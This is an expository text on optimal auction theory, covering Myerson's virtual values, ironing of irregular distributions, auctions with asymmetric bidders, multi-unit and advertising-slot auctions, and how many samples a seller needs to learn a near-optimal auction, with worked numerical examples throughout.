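When both bidders value the item at 0.9, bidder 1 had only a 10 percent chance of a higher value, while bidder 2 had a 55 percent chance. A small price cut from 0.9 therefore gives up more expected revenue from bidder 2's existing sales. It also adds only half as much sale probability, because bidder 2's values have half the probability density. Per unit of added sale probability, the lost revenue is 0.1 for bidder 1 and 1.1 for bidder 2. Subtracting these amounts from 0.9 gives virtual values of 0.8 and −0.2.

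Myerson described this discrimination as a way to discourage the stronger bidder from understating a high value. In a plain second-price auction, bidder 2 with a value of 1.9 always wins and pays bidder 1's value, which averages 0.5. In the optimal auction, bidder 2 still always wins but pays 1.125 on average, because the auction adds a bonus to the weaker rival's bid and sets a higher reserve. The seller accepts some sales to bidder 1, and some lost sales, to get these higher payments.

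Maximizing revenue makes the auction inefficient. The item stays unsold with probability 1/4 and goes to the bidder with the lower value with probability 1/8. Compared with a second-price auction without a reserve, the winner's average value for the item falls from 13/12 to 11/12, counting no sale as zero, and the bidders' average combined gain falls from 2/3 to 13/48. Bidder 1 wins more often, though, with probability 5/16 instead of 1/4.

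Bulow and Roberts give an example in which the bidders' ranges don't overlap. Bidder A's value is uniform on [0,10] and bidder B's is uniform on [10,30], so everybody knows in advance that B values the item more. An ascending auction earns A's value, which is 5 on average, because the price stops rising when A drops out. A minimum bid of 15 raises the average revenue to 11.25. In the optimal auction, the virtual values are 2v − 10 for A and 2v − 30 for B, so B's value has to exceed A's by more than 10 for B to win. If A's value is 8 and B's is 17, A wins and pays 7. A wins almost 19 percent of the time, and the average revenue is about 12.08.

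A bidder can also end up worse off when the values it might have for the item increase. Suppose a single bidder's value is equally likely to be 1 or 1.5. The seller's best price is 1, so the bidder always buys and gains 0.25 on average. If the higher value increases to 3, the seller charges 3, which earns 1.5 on average, compared with 1 from the old price. The bidder then buys half as often and gains nothing. Bulow and Roberts compare this with a monopolist who responds to higher demand by selling less.

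### First-price auctions between unlike bidders

When bidders differ, neither a first-price nor a second-price auction is optimal in general, and the first-price auction is also much harder to analyze. Each bidder's best bid depends on how far below their values the others bid, so the equilibrium bids are described by a system of coupled differential equations.

Vickrey found a solution for this section's example. Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, give the equilibrium bids without a reserve as

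s_1(v) = (4/(3v))·(1 − √(1 − 3v²/4)) and s_2(v) = (4/(3v))·(√(1 + 3v²/4) − 1).

Both bidders bid between 0 and 2/3. Bidder 1 bids more than half their value because bidder 2 is a stronger competitor than an identical rival would be. Bidder 2 bids less than half their value. If bidder 1's value is 0.8 and bidder 2's is 1, they bid about 0.465 and 0.431, so bidder 1 wins despite having the lower value.

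The first-price auction therefore favors the weaker bidder, as the optimal auction does, but by the wrong amount. With a value of 0.8, bidder 1 beats rival values up to about 1.11, compared with 1.3 in the optimal auction. With a value of 1, bidder 1 bids 2/3 and beats every possible rival value, but in the optimal auction would beat only values up to 1.5. Solving the bid formulas for the values shows that both bids are at most b with probability 32b²/(16 − 9b⁴), so the average winning bid is about 0.459. This is more than the 0.417 from a second-price auction without a reserve, so favoring the weaker bidder does raise the winner's average virtual value in this case.

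Most distributions have no exact solution like this. One exception is the case of two bidders whose values are uniform on any two intervals. Vickrey posed this problem in 1961, and Kaplan and Zamir (2007), in *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions with Uniform Distributions*, solved it in general, with and without a minimum bid. Roughgarden and colleagues show that one can still bound the inefficiency without finding the equilibrium. In any equilibrium of a first-price auction with independent values, the winner's average value is at least 63 percent of the highest possible.

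Computing an equilibrium numerically can be hard too. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (2021) proves that the problem is PPAD-complete if bids come in discrete steps and bidders may hold different beliefs about the same rival. No efficient algorithm is known for any PPAD-complete problem. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions*, gave the first efficient algorithms for bidders whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Their result leaves open whether the problem is hard when independent bidders have different distributions and agree about what those are. Bidders in the optimal auction don't need to compute an equilibrium, because each only has to report a value.

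### When the virtual value falls

Suppose a bidder's value is uniform on [0,3] with probability 3/4 and uniform on [3,8] with probability 1/4, a mixture that researchers have also used to test neural networks. The density is 1/4 below 3 and 1/20 above it, which gives

φ(v) = 2v − 4 for v below 3, and φ(v) = 2v − 8 for v above 3.

The virtual value rises to 2, drops to −2 at v = 3, and then rises to 8. Whether the price is just below or just above 3, about a quarter of bidders would buy anyway and would receive any discount. The virtual value drops because the density just above 3 is a fifth of the density just below it, so the same small price cut brings in a fifth as many extra sales.

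If the seller skips ironing, her auction is no longer truthful. Suppose two bidders have this distribution and one reports 2.8, which has a virtual value of 1.6. The other would win with a report between 2.8 and 3, lose with a report between 3 and 4.8, and win again above 4.8. If the second bidder's value is 4, she loses by reporting it truthfully but wins by reporting 2.9. The allocation isn't monotone, so no payment rule can make the auction truthful. The higher of the two virtual values, counted as zero when both are negative, averages 1.86 in this example, but no truthful auction can earn that much.

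### Ironing as the concave hull of the revenue curve

Ironing replaces φ with a function that never falls. The seller starts from the revenue curve R(q), the revenue from a price that sells with probability q. For this mixture,

R(q) = 8q − 20q² for q up to 1/4, and R(q) = 4q − 4q² for larger q.

The curve rises to 0.8 at a price of 4, dips to 0.75 at a price of 3, and peaks at 1 at a price of 2. The *concave hull* R̄ is the lowest concave curve that never lies below R. It follows R except across the dip, which it bridges with a straight line. The *ironed virtual value* φ̄ is the slope of R̄. The slope of a concave curve never increases as q grows, and higher values correspond to smaller q, so φ̄ never falls as the value rises.

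The seller can reach the straight part of the hull by randomizing her price. To sell to one bidder with probability 1/4 at a fixed price, she must charge 3, which earns 0.75. If she instead charges 2.38 with probability 0.31 and 4.38 with probability 0.69, she still sells with probability 1/4 but earns about 0.845. Bulow and Roberts make the same point with a monopolist who has 20 units and a similar demand curve. She earns 1,200 by selling all 20 at 60, but 1,250 by selling 15 at 65 and the other five at 55 each through a lottery among the next 15 customers.

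To find the straight part, it is easier to work with the virtual value directly. The ironed level m must equal the average of φ over the interval it replaces, with each value weighted by its density. Skreta (2007), in *Optimal Auctions with General Distributions*, derives this condition from Myerson's construction. In the example, the interval starts where 2v − 4 = m and ends where 2v − 8 = m. Between the start and 3, φ lies above m, and the weighted excess is (2 − m)²/16. Between 3 and the end, φ lies below m, and the weighted shortfall is (2 + m)²/80. Setting them equal gives

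√5·(2 − m) = 2 + m, so m = 3 − √5 ≈ 0.764.

The interval runs from (4 + m)/2 ≈ 2.38 to (8 + m)/2 ≈ 4.38 and contains about 22 percent of bidders.

| Value v | Virtual value | Ironed virtual value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.38 | 2v − 4, from −4 to 0.76 | the same |
| 2.38 to 3 | 2v − 4, from 0.76 to 2 | 0.76 |
| 3 to 4.38 | 2v − 8, from −2 to 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 4.38 to 8 | 2v − 8, from 0.76 to 8 | the same |

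The virtual value falls only at v = 3, but the flat part extends well to both sides. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) notes that, in general, ironing flattens the regions where the virtual value falls and also some of the values around them. The reserve is 2, where φ̄ is zero. The raw virtual value is also zero at v = 4, so a seller who solves φ(v) = 0 must avoid that solution, which earns only 0.8.

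Myerson interpreted the ironed virtual value as the highest value the seller could place on keeping the item and still be willing to sell to this bidder, if there were no others, at a price of v or less. As the seller's own value for the item rises past 0.764, her best price for a lone bidder jumps from just under 2.38 to just over 4.38. At exactly 0.764, prices of 2.38 and 4.38 bring her the same expected profit, about 0.65. Prices strictly between 2.38 and 4.38 are never best, whatever the item is worth to her, so she has no reason to separate bidders whose values lie in that interval.

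### Why pooling loses nothing

The seller cannot do better than to give everyone in an interval the same priority, even though this ignores what those bidders tell her about their values. The argument is short and uses the fact that a truthful auction's revenue from one bidder is an average of points on that bidder's revenue curve, taken at the prices where the bidder's chance of winning increases.

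Replacing R with R̄ in this average gives the bidder's expected ironed virtual value when winning. Since R̄ is never below R, the revenue of any truthful auction is at most the average ironed virtual value of its winner. That average is highest when the item always goes to the bidder with the highest ironed virtual value, or stays with the seller if all the ironed virtual values are negative. No truthful auction can earn more than this highest average.

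The ironed auction's revenue equals the ceiling. All values inside a pooled interval have the same φ̄, so a bidder's chance of winning is constant there, and none of the prices in the average fall strictly inside the interval. R̄ therefore equals R at every price in the average. Brown University's *Non-regular Distributions & Ironing* (2025) gives the same proof using integration by parts. The gap between the two averages is the integral of R̄ − R times the rate at which the chance of winning changes, and this integral is zero because the chance of winning is constant wherever R̄ exceeds R.

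For two bidders from the mixture, the ironed auction earns about 1.764. A second-price auction earns 1.417 without a reserve and 1.75 with a reserve of 2. The reserve accounts for nearly all the gain, and pooling adds less than 1 percent. Even when bidders share the same distribution, as they do here, a second-price auction with a reserve can fall short of the optimum if that distribution is irregular.

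### Ties and prices inside the interval

With regular distributions on an interval, ties in virtual value have probability zero. Ironing makes ties common, so the seller needs a rule for breaking them, and that rule must not depend on what the tied bidders reported within the ironed interval. If she gives the item to the tied bidder with the higher value, the auction for the two identical bidders becomes a second-price auction with a reserve of 2 again, and the revenue drops to 1.75.

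Myerson broke ties at random with equal chances. If both bidders' values are in the interval, the winner of the coin toss pays 2.38. If one bidder's value is above 4.38 and the other's is in the interval, the first wins outright and pays 3.38. At that price, a bidder with a value of 4.38 would be indifferent between buying for certain and having a half chance of buying at 2.38. With two rivals in the interval, the price for winning outright is about 3.72. The price therefore depends on how many rivals are tied, not just on the highest rival report. According to *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information* (2026), this dependence is why it is harder to work out how much revenue Myerson's auction guarantees when the seller has only partial information about the distributions.

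Bulow and Roberts observe that the seller could replace the coin toss by always favoring the tied bidder whose name comes first in the alphabet. If the other bidder's report is in the interval, the favored bidder wins by reporting at least 2.38 and pays 2.38. If the favored bidder's report is in the interval, the other bidder must report more than 4.38 to win and pays 4.38. These prices average 3.38, and the expected revenue is the same as with the coin toss. The optimal auction can therefore be deterministic even if the distributions are irregular.

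### Discrete and mixed distributions

If a bidder has finitely many possible values, the revenue curve is a set of points, and the virtual values are the slopes between neighboring points. *On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions* (2026) irons these slopes by drawing the concave hull over the points. Consecutive values under one straight piece of the hull form an *ironing block*, and they all get the slope of that piece as their ironed virtual value.

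Suppose a bidder's value is 2, 3 or 6 with probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Price | Sale probability | Revenue | Virtual value at this value | Ironed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.57 | 1 |

Without ironing, the seller would sell to a lone bidder who reports 2 or 6 but refuse one who reports 3. To iron by hand, she finds two neighboring values where the virtual value falls, merges them into a block, and gives the block the probability-weighted average of their virtual values. Here that average is (0.7 × 1.57 − 0.1 × 3)/0.8 = 1. She repeats this, treating each block as a single value, until the virtual values no longer fall. The same routine works for a continuous distribution approximated on a grid.

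Ties now have positive probability even without ironing, because two bidders can have the same virtual value. *Optimality of Separate Selling with Finite-Support Values* (2026) splits the item evenly among the bidders with the highest strictly positive ironed virtual value. It leaves the item unsold when the highest is exactly zero, which doesn't reduce expected revenue. For each winner, the seller applies the payment rule to the list of possible values. If a bidder wins outright with a report of 6 and would lose with the next value down, 3, the price is 6, the lowest possible value that still wins.

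Mixed distributions combine a continuous part with single values that have positive probability. Skreta warns that regularity fails much more often for these and for discrete distributions than for continuous ones. The seller must also account for gaps between possible values, which Skreta's own worked example fails to do. In the example, a buyer's value is 1/6 with probability 1/3 and otherwise uniform on [1/3,1]. Skreta assigns the value 1/6 a virtual value of 1/6, obtains a positive ironed level of 0.054, and concludes that the seller should never keep the item. But with only this buyer, always selling means charging 1/6, while a price of 1/2 sells half the time and earns 1/4. Selling at 1/6 instead of 1/3 gives every higher-value buyer a discount of 1/6, so the virtual value should be −1/6. The hull of the revenue curve then gives an ironed level of about −0.18 for values from 1/6 to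 0.41, and a reserve of 1/2.

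## Selling several identical units

A seller with k identical units, facing bidders who each want at most one, can use almost the same procedure as a seller with a single item. Each bidder's virtual value is derived separately and does not depend on the number of units, so expected revenue still equals the expected sum of the winners' virtual values. The only change is that the winning probabilities may now add up to k instead of 1. The seller irons the virtual values where necessary, then sells to the k bidders with the highest ones, excluding anyone whose virtual value is negative.

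Bulow and Roberts call this a "(k + 1)st marginal revenue" auction. As with one item, each winner pays the lowest report that would still have won. In the regular case, this is the report at which the winner's virtual value equals the (k + 1)-th highest virtual value, or the winner's own reserve if the (k + 1)-th highest is negative.

Winners can pay different prices for identical units. Suppose there are two units, bidder 1's value is uniform on [0,1], and the values of bidders 2 and 3 are uniform on [0,2]. They report 0.8, 1.5 and 1.2, so their virtual values are 0.6, 1 and 0.4. Bidders 1 and 2 win. Bidder 1 pays 0.7 and bidder 2 pays 1.2, because at those values their virtual values would equal bidder 3's.

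If all bidders share the same regular distribution, the optimal auction for k units is a (k + 1)-th price auction with a reserve. The k highest bidders who meet the reserve win, and each pays the larger of the (k + 1)-th highest bid and the reserve. If winners instead paid the lowest winning bid, the auction would not be truthful, since the bidder who made that bid could lower the price by bidding less.

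### Two units and three bidders

With two units and three bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], the virtual value is 2v − 1 and the reserve is 1/2, as it was for one item.

| Bidders with values of at least 1/2 | Probability | Average revenue without a reserve | Average revenue with a reserve of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| One | 3/8 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Two | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1 |
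| Three | 1/8 | 5/4 | 5/4 |
| All cases together | 1 | 1/2 | 23/32 ≈ 0.719 |

The reserve raises revenue by 44 percent, compared with 25 percent for one item and two bidders. It matters more when the stock is large relative to the number of bidders, because there is less competition to hold up the price. For the same three bidders, the revenues are:

| Units for sale | Without a reserve | With a reserve of 1/2 |
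|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 17/32 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 23/32 |
| 3 | 0 | 24/32 |

Without a reserve, adding a second unit does not increase the seller's revenue, and adding a third reduces it to zero because every bidder wins and pays nothing. With the reserve, each extra unit increases revenue a little. Once there are enough units for everyone, the auction amounts to offering each bidder a fixed price of 1/2.

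*Optimal Mechanisms* (Hartline, 2013) explains why the best reserve doesn't depend on the number of units or bidders. The reserve affects the price only when too few rivals bid above it to set a higher one, and the seller then faces the same choice as she would with a single bidder.

Bulow and Roberts extend the rule to a seller who can make more units at a rising cost. She keeps selling as long as the next bidder's virtual value exceeds the cost of the next unit. Suppose the first unit costs her nothing, the second costs 0.3, and the three uniform bidders report 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The second-highest virtual value is 0.4, so she makes the second unit. Both winners pay 0.65, the report at which a bidder's virtual value equals the second unit's cost. If the second report had been 0.62, with a virtual value of 0.24, she would have sold only one unit.

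### When each bidder has one private number

The same reasoning applies whenever each bidder is either served or not and has a single private value for being served. The seller considers every set of bidders she can serve together and chooses the one with the highest *virtual welfare*, which is the sum of its members' virtual values minus any cost of serving them.

To see why this rule is monotone, fix everybody's report except bidder i's. Let W_in be the highest virtual welfare the seller can get from the others if she must serve i, and W_out the highest she can get if she must not. Bidder i wins when

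φ_i(v_i) + W_in ≥ W_out.

W_in and W_out do not depend on bidder i's report, so if φ_i never decreases, the bidder wins above some threshold and loses below it. The price is the lowest value at which φ_i reaches W_out − W_in. Hartline describes this as running the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism on virtual values and then converting the resulting prices back into ordinary ones. That mechanism generalizes the second-price auction.

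One of Hartline's examples is a network whose users want to send messages that may compete for the same links. Suppose bidder 1's message needs two links, bidder 2's needs only the first and bidder 3's only the second. The seller can serve either bidder 1 alone or bidders 2 and 3 together. Values are uniform on [0,1], and the bidders report 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7. Their virtual values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so bidders 2 and 3 win because their total of 1 exceeds bidder 1's 0.9. Bidder 2 pays 0.75, the report at which the two would tie with bidder 1, and by the same rule bidder 3 pays 0.65.

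If bidder 2 had reported 0.7 instead, the pair's total virtual value would have been 0.8 and bidder 1 would have won at a price of 0.9, even though the pair values the links at 1.4 and bidder 1 values them at 0.95. When k identical units are sold to bidders with the same value distribution, the only inefficiency comes from unsold units. In the network, the seller may also serve the wrong bidders, although all three have the same distribution, because the virtual value subtracts 1 − v for each bidder served, and this happens twice for a pair.

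Finding the best set can be computationally hard. In another of Hartline's examples, a company leases network links to stream live video to its viewers. It pays for each link once, however many viewers use it, so the cost of serving a group of viewers is the cost of the cheapest tree of links that reaches them all. Computer scientists call this the weighted Steiner tree problem, and it is much harder than finding the cheapest tree that connects every point in a network. The monotonicity argument relies on the seller finding the exact optimum. If she uses a shortcut that finds only a good set, she has to check separately that raising a bid never makes a winning bidder lose.

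### Advertising slots

This framework also covers online advertising, where winners receive different amounts of the same thing. Suppose a search page has two slots, which bring 100 and 60 clicks a day whichever advertiser occupies them. Each advertiser has one private value per click. The payment identity and the revenue formula still hold if X is the expected number of clicks instead of the probability of winning. The seller maximizes the sum of clicks times virtual values, so she gives the better slot to the advertiser with the highest virtual value and the other slot to the one with the second highest, excluding anyone whose virtual value is negative.

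Suppose values per click are uniformly distributed between $0 and $1, and three advertisers report $0.90, $0.70 and $0.40. The third gets no clicks because its report is below the reserve of $0.50. The second gets 60 clicks at the reserve and pays $30. The first gets 100 clicks. It would have won 60 of them with any report from $0.50 to $0.70 and gets the other 40 by reporting more than $0.70, so it pays 60 × $0.50 + 40 × $0.70 = $58.

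If the first advertiser were charged the next bid, $0.70, for all 100 clicks, the auction would no longer be truthful. The advertiser would gain $20 from the top slot but could gain $24 by underbidding to take the second slot at $0.50 a click. Under the correct payment, the advertiser gains $32 from the top slot.

In *Optimal Auction Design and Equilibrium Selection in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Edelman and Schwarz (2010) found that a search engine's optimal reserve depends neither on the number of bidders nor on how quickly clicks decline from one slot to the next. In the example, the reserve stays at $0.50 whether the second slot brings 10 clicks or 90. The reserve also raises the payments of advertisers who bid far above it. Without a reserve, the second advertiser would pay $0.40 a click, or $24 in total, and the first would pay $52 instead of $58.

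### Buyers who want several units

A (k + 1)-th price auction is no longer truthful if a bidder wants more than one unit. Suppose there are two units and a reserve of 0.5. One bidder values a first unit at 0.9 and a second at 0.65, and a rival who wants only one unit bids 0.6. If the first bidder bids truthfully, they win both units at 0.6 each and gain 0.35. If they bid for only one unit, they get it for 0.5 and gain 0.40. Bidding for fewer units can pay off because a bid for an additional unit can raise the price of the units a bidder would win anyway. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) studies this incentive. Treasury, spectrum and electricity auctions all sell many related goods in this way.

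Maskin and Riley (1989) found the optimal auction for buyers who want several units, provided that one private number v determines a buyer's whole demand curve, in *Optimal Multi-unit Auctions*. Their companion article, *Monopoly with Incomplete Information* (1984), works out the same kind of formula in detail for a monopolist who can produce any quantity at a constant unit cost.

Write p(q; v) for the most that a buyer with parameter v would pay for the q-th unit. A buyer with a slightly higher v who copies this buyer gains the increase in p on every unit, so the virtual value of the q-th unit is

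p(q; v) − ((1 − F(v))/f(v)) · ∂p(q; v)/∂v.

The seller awards the units one at a time, each to the buyer with the highest virtual value for their next unit, and stops when the stock runs out or the highest virtual value is negative.

Suppose two buyers compete for two units. Each buyer's value v for a first unit is uniform on [0,1], and a second unit is worth half as much. The virtual values are 2v − 1 for the first unit and half of that for the second. If the buyers report 0.9 and 0.6, the first buyer's virtual values are 0.8 and 0.4, and the second buyer's are 0.2 and 0.1. The first buyer has the two highest virtual values and so gets both units, even though that buyer values a second unit at only 0.45 and the other buyer values a first at 0.6.

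The winner would have received one unit with any report above 0.55 and both with any report above 0.7. The first unit therefore costs 0.55, and the second costs half of 0.7, or 0.35. These prices depend only on the rival's report, so the winner cannot lower them by asking for less.

Maskin and Riley's central assumption about the demand curve is that a higher v raises p at every quantity where p is positive. Buyers' demand curves then never cross, so it is clear which buyers are stronger. They also assume that, at any given quantity, demand is at least as price-elastic for buyers with a higher v, so the seller can't gain by using lotteries. They scale v so that each equal step up in v raises p by no more than the step before. If v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) also rises with v, stronger buyers get more. If it falls somewhere, the seller may have to give the same quantity to all buyers in an interval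 of v, as in ironing.

### Quantity discounts

The optimal price per unit often falls with the quantity bought. For a monopolist with no production costs and a single buyer whose demand price is p(q; v) = v − q, with v uniform on [0,1], the virtual value of the q-th unit is 2v − 1 − q. Quantities are divisible in this example. A buyer with v above 1/2 gets q = 2v − 1 and pays

T(q) = q/2 − q²/4,

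or 1/2 − q/4 per unit. A buyer with v = 0.75 gets half a unit at a price of 0.375 per unit, while a buyer with v = 1 gets one unit for 0.25. This schedule earns 1/12, or about 0.083, on average. The best constant unit price, 1/3, earns 2/27, or about 0.074.

The discount comes from the term that the virtual value subtracts. This term is zero for the strongest buyer, so the seller supplies the efficient quantity and charges only marginal cost for the last unit. She sells weaker buyers less than the efficient quantity, because selling them more would force her to charge stronger buyers less. Under their other assumptions, Maskin and Riley prove that the unit price falls over the whole range of quantities if f/(1 − F) never falls as v rises and the gap between a strong and a weak buyer's demand prices doesn't widen with quantity. They observe that sellers may avoid quantity premiums because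 customers can evade them by making several small purchases. Under these conditions, however, a seller wouldn't want premiums even if she could enforce them.

### When the second unit has its own private value

The derivation fails if a buyer's values for the first and second units, v_1 and v_2, are separate private numbers. Bikhchandani and Mishra (2020) study one such buyer in *Selling Two Identical Objects*. The buyer's *type*, meaning the buyer's private information about their own values, now has two dimensions. A buyer with values 0.9 and 0.2 is neither stronger nor weaker than one with values 0.6 and 0.5, so there is no single order of buyers to integrate along.

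Truthfulness still requires a bidder's utility to be a convex function of the values, and its slopes with respect to the two values must equal the probabilities of getting the first and second units. When a bidder has only one value, any winning probability that never falls as the value rises is the slope of some convex function. Here, both probabilities must be slopes of the same convex function, so the seller cannot choose them separately.

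Suppose (v_1, v_2) is uniform over all pairs with 0 ≤ v_2 ≤ v_1 ≤ 1. A seller who treats the two units as separate markets would maximize p(1 − p²) for the first and p(1 − p)² for the second, which gives prices of about 0.577 and 0.333. But a buyer with values 0.55 and 0.5 would refuse a single unit at 0.577 and yet buy both for 0.911, so demand for the first unit depends on the price of the second. These prices earn about 0.540 on average, while charging 2/3 for one unit and about 0.862 for both earns 0.549. The difference is small, but a seller who computed a virtual value for each unit separately would not have found the better prices.

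No general solution is known even for one buyer and two units, and the best mechanism may involve lotteries. Bikhchandani and Mishra show that if a second unit is worth less than the first and the joint density f satisfies 3f(v) + v·∇f(v) ≥ 0, where ∇f is the vector of its slopes, some optimal mechanism sells the first unit either for certain or not at all. A uniform density satisfies this condition because its slopes are zero. The mechanism may still need a lottery for the second unit unless the density meets further conditions. If the second unit is worth more than the first and a similar condition holds, it is optimal to sell the two only as a bundle, at one take-it-or-leave-it price.

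## Estimating the value distributions from data

A seller who wants to compute virtual values rarely has a formula for F_i. She has past bids or a forecast, and either can be wrong. Myerson ended his paper with the operations researcher's warning of "garbage-in, garbage-out". With private values, wrong distributions reduce her revenue, but his auction remains truthful.

This protection is weaker when values are not private. Myerson also allows bidders to revise their values after learning a rival's estimate, for example when a painting could be a copy. The price then includes the seller's estimate of that revision. If the seller's estimate is 0.1 too high, a bidder who barely wins pays 0.1 more than the item is worth to them, and would do better to report a lower value and lose.

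For private values, the earlier example of two bidders with values uniform on [0,1] shows how much revenue a poor estimate can lose. A second-price auction with reserve r earns 1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³ in expectation, whatever distribution the seller assumed when she chose r.

| Seller believes values are uniform on | Reserve she sets | Revenue she earns |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| [0, 1], which is correct | 0.5 | 0.417 |
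| [0, 1.2] | 0.6 | 0.405 |
| [0, 1.5] | 0.75 | 0.333 |
| [0, 2] | 1 | 0 |

Small errors in the reserve price reduce revenue only slightly, because revenue is nearly flat around the best reserve. Large errors lose more revenue when the reserve is too high than when it is too low. A reserve 0.25 too low keeps half the gain over an auction without a reserve, while one 0.25 too high loses all of it.

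### Learning the auction from samples

Cole and Roughgarden (2015), in *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization*, asked how much data a seller needs. In their model, she sees m past values drawn from each of n bidders' distributions, chooses a truthful auction, and runs it on new values from the same distributions. She wants an expected revenue of at least 1 − ε times what Myerson's auction would earn if she knew the distributions.

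The model assumes that the data are bidders' true values. Bids from a first-price auction are not true values, and even in a truthful auction, bidders have a reason to understate their values if they expect their bids to raise the reserve price in later auctions.

The seller can treat the samples as if they were the distribution. She gives each of the m samples probability 1/m, draws the revenue curve, irons it and runs Myerson's auction. Cole and Roughgarden call this the *empirical Myerson auction*. Ironing is usually necessary even if the true distribution is regular, because a finite sample has random clumps and gaps.

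The virtual value is hard to estimate because its formula divides by the density f(v). The share of samples above v is a good estimate of 1 − F(v), but no number of samples gives a reliable estimate of f(v) at every point if the density can change abruptly. Cole and Roughgarden therefore used a weaker guarantee to bound the lost revenue. They proved that, except at the highest values, the estimated virtual value at a given sale probability lies, up to a small error, between the true virtual values at slightly higher and slightly lower sale probabilities.

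In the other approach, the seller lists candidate auctions, computes what each would have earned on the samples, and picks the best, without estimating virtual values. If values lie between 0 and 1 and there are N candidates, about log(N)/ε² samples make all N estimates accurate to within ε. Guo, Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Single-parameter Revenue Maximization*, explain why this takes many samples. Rounding values to steps of ε leaves about n/ε virtual values, and their ranking against each other and against zero determines the auction. That makes N about (n/ε + 1)!, so the seller needs roughly n/ε³ samples.

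A smaller class of auctions needs fewer samples but may not contain a good auction. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2014) makes this trade-off explicit by limiting the complexity of the candidate auctions. Without a limit, an easy linear program can find the auction that earns the most on the samples, but its revenue there may be a poor estimate of its revenue on new bidders. The same trade-off applies to neural auctions, since the architecture defines the class.

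### Why rare high values mislead

Suppose a single bidder's value is uniform on [0,1], except that one time in a thousand it is 40. A price of 1/2 earns about 0.25 on average, and a price of 40 earns 0.04. Nearly one in ten sets of 100 samples includes a 40. The price of 40 then appears to sell with probability 1/100 and earn 0.4, so the seller chooses it and loses most of the revenue she could have earned.

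Cole and Roughgarden correct this by discarding a small fraction of the highest samples. If a bidder later reports a value above the largest remaining sample, the auction uses that value as the bidder's virtual value. With one bidder, a seller can instead consider only prices that some minimum share of the samples meet or exceed. Guo and colleagues note that the right minimum depends on the kind of distribution, which the seller may not know. They add that without a minimum, her revenue may never approach the optimum for some regular distributions.

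Their own method shades every estimate. If a share q of a bidder's samples lie at or above some value, the seller replaces q with

max{0, q − √(2q(1 − q)·L/m) − 4L/m}, where L = ln(2mn/δ)

and δ is the probability of failure she will accept. She then runs Myerson's auction for the shaded distributions. The square root is roughly the random error in q, and the last term wipes out values that appear in only a few samples.

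In the example, with δ = 0.1 and 100 samples, the price of 40 now appears to earn nothing. But the formula is very conservative with so little data. If the ordinary samples are spread evenly, it gives a price of about 0.24, which earns 0.18 instead of 0.25. With 10,000 samples, the price is about 0.485 and the loss is negligible.

Underestimating values is safer than overestimating them because of a property called *strong revenue monotonicity*. If bidders' true value distributions are higher than the ones for which the seller designed an optimal auction, the auction earns at least as much as it would have on the lower distributions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shaded distributions lie below the true ones, so the auction earns at least the revenue the seller calculates from the shaded distributions.

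It remains to bound what she gives up by shading. Guo and colleagues compare the true distributions with versions shaded about twice as much, which lie below the seller's estimate. For values in [0,1], their argument is roughly that:

- telling the two sets of distributions apart takes at least about m/n samples;
- estimating any auction's revenue to within ε takes only about 1/ε² samples;
- if an auction's revenue differed by much more than ε between them, estimating it would tell them apart.

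Once m/n is larger than 1/ε², such a difference is impossible. The seller therefore needs only about n/ε² samples from each bidder, instead of n/ε³.

### How many samples are enough

Some restriction on the distributions is unavoidable. Cole and Roughgarden consider a bidder whose value is M² with probability 1/M and otherwise zero. The best price, M², earns M on average. But if M is 10,000, a seller with 100 samples has a 99 percent chance of seeing only zeros, and then has to guess M. For any number of samples, some M is large enough to cause this problem.

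Guo and colleagues found almost matching upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed from each bidder for four classes of distributions. In the table, n is the number of bidders, whose distributions may all differ. In the first three rows, ε is the fraction of the optimal revenue that the seller loses, and in the last row it is the absolute amount lost. All entries omit constants and logarithmic factors.

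| Distributions | Samples needed and sufficient | Best earlier upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | n/ε³ | n/ε⁴ |
| Monotone hazard rate | n/ε² | n/ε³ |
| Values between 1 and H | nH/ε² | nH/ε³ |
| Values between 0 and 1, absolute loss | n/ε² | n/ε³ |

A distribution has a *monotone hazard rate* if f/(1 − F) never falls as the value rises, which makes the virtual value rise at least as fast as the value. The exponential distribution has the heaviest tail that this condition allows. Regular distributions can have much heavier tails, so rare high values matter more and the seller needs more data. Halving the loss takes eight times as many samples for regular distributions and four times as many for distributions with a monotone hazard rate.

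Cole and Roughgarden's original upper bound for regular distributions was n¹⁰/ε⁷, again ignoring logarithms. With ten bidders and a loss of 10 percent, that is 10¹⁷, while n/ε³ is 10,000. Both figures leave out constants, so they are useful for comparing the bounds but not for deciding how much data to collect. The shading method takes little more computing time than sorting the samples, and it also applies to sales of identical units.

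The number of samples needed grows with n because the bidders have different value distributions. In the lower-bound example of Guo and colleagues, one bidder has a known value and wins by default. Each of the others has one of two similar distributions. When such a bidder's value falls in a certain range, the bidder should beat the default winner under only one of the two. Values fall in that range with probability of about 1/n, so only about one sample in n helps the seller tell which distribution a bidder has. Cole and Roughgarden note that if all bidders share one regular distribution, the number of samples needed depends only on ε. A seller satisfied with a quarter of the optimal revenue needs only one sample from each bidder.

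### Finding another bidder instead

That one-sample guarantee extends a result by Bulow and Klemperer (1996) for a seller who doesn't estimate the value distribution. *Auctions Versus Negotiations* proved that a second-price or ascending auction with n + 1 bidders and no reserve earns at least as much on average as the optimal auction with n bidders. With values uniform on [0,1], an auction with three bidders and no reserve earns an average of 1/2, the mean second-highest value, while one with two bidders and the optimal reserve earns 5/12.

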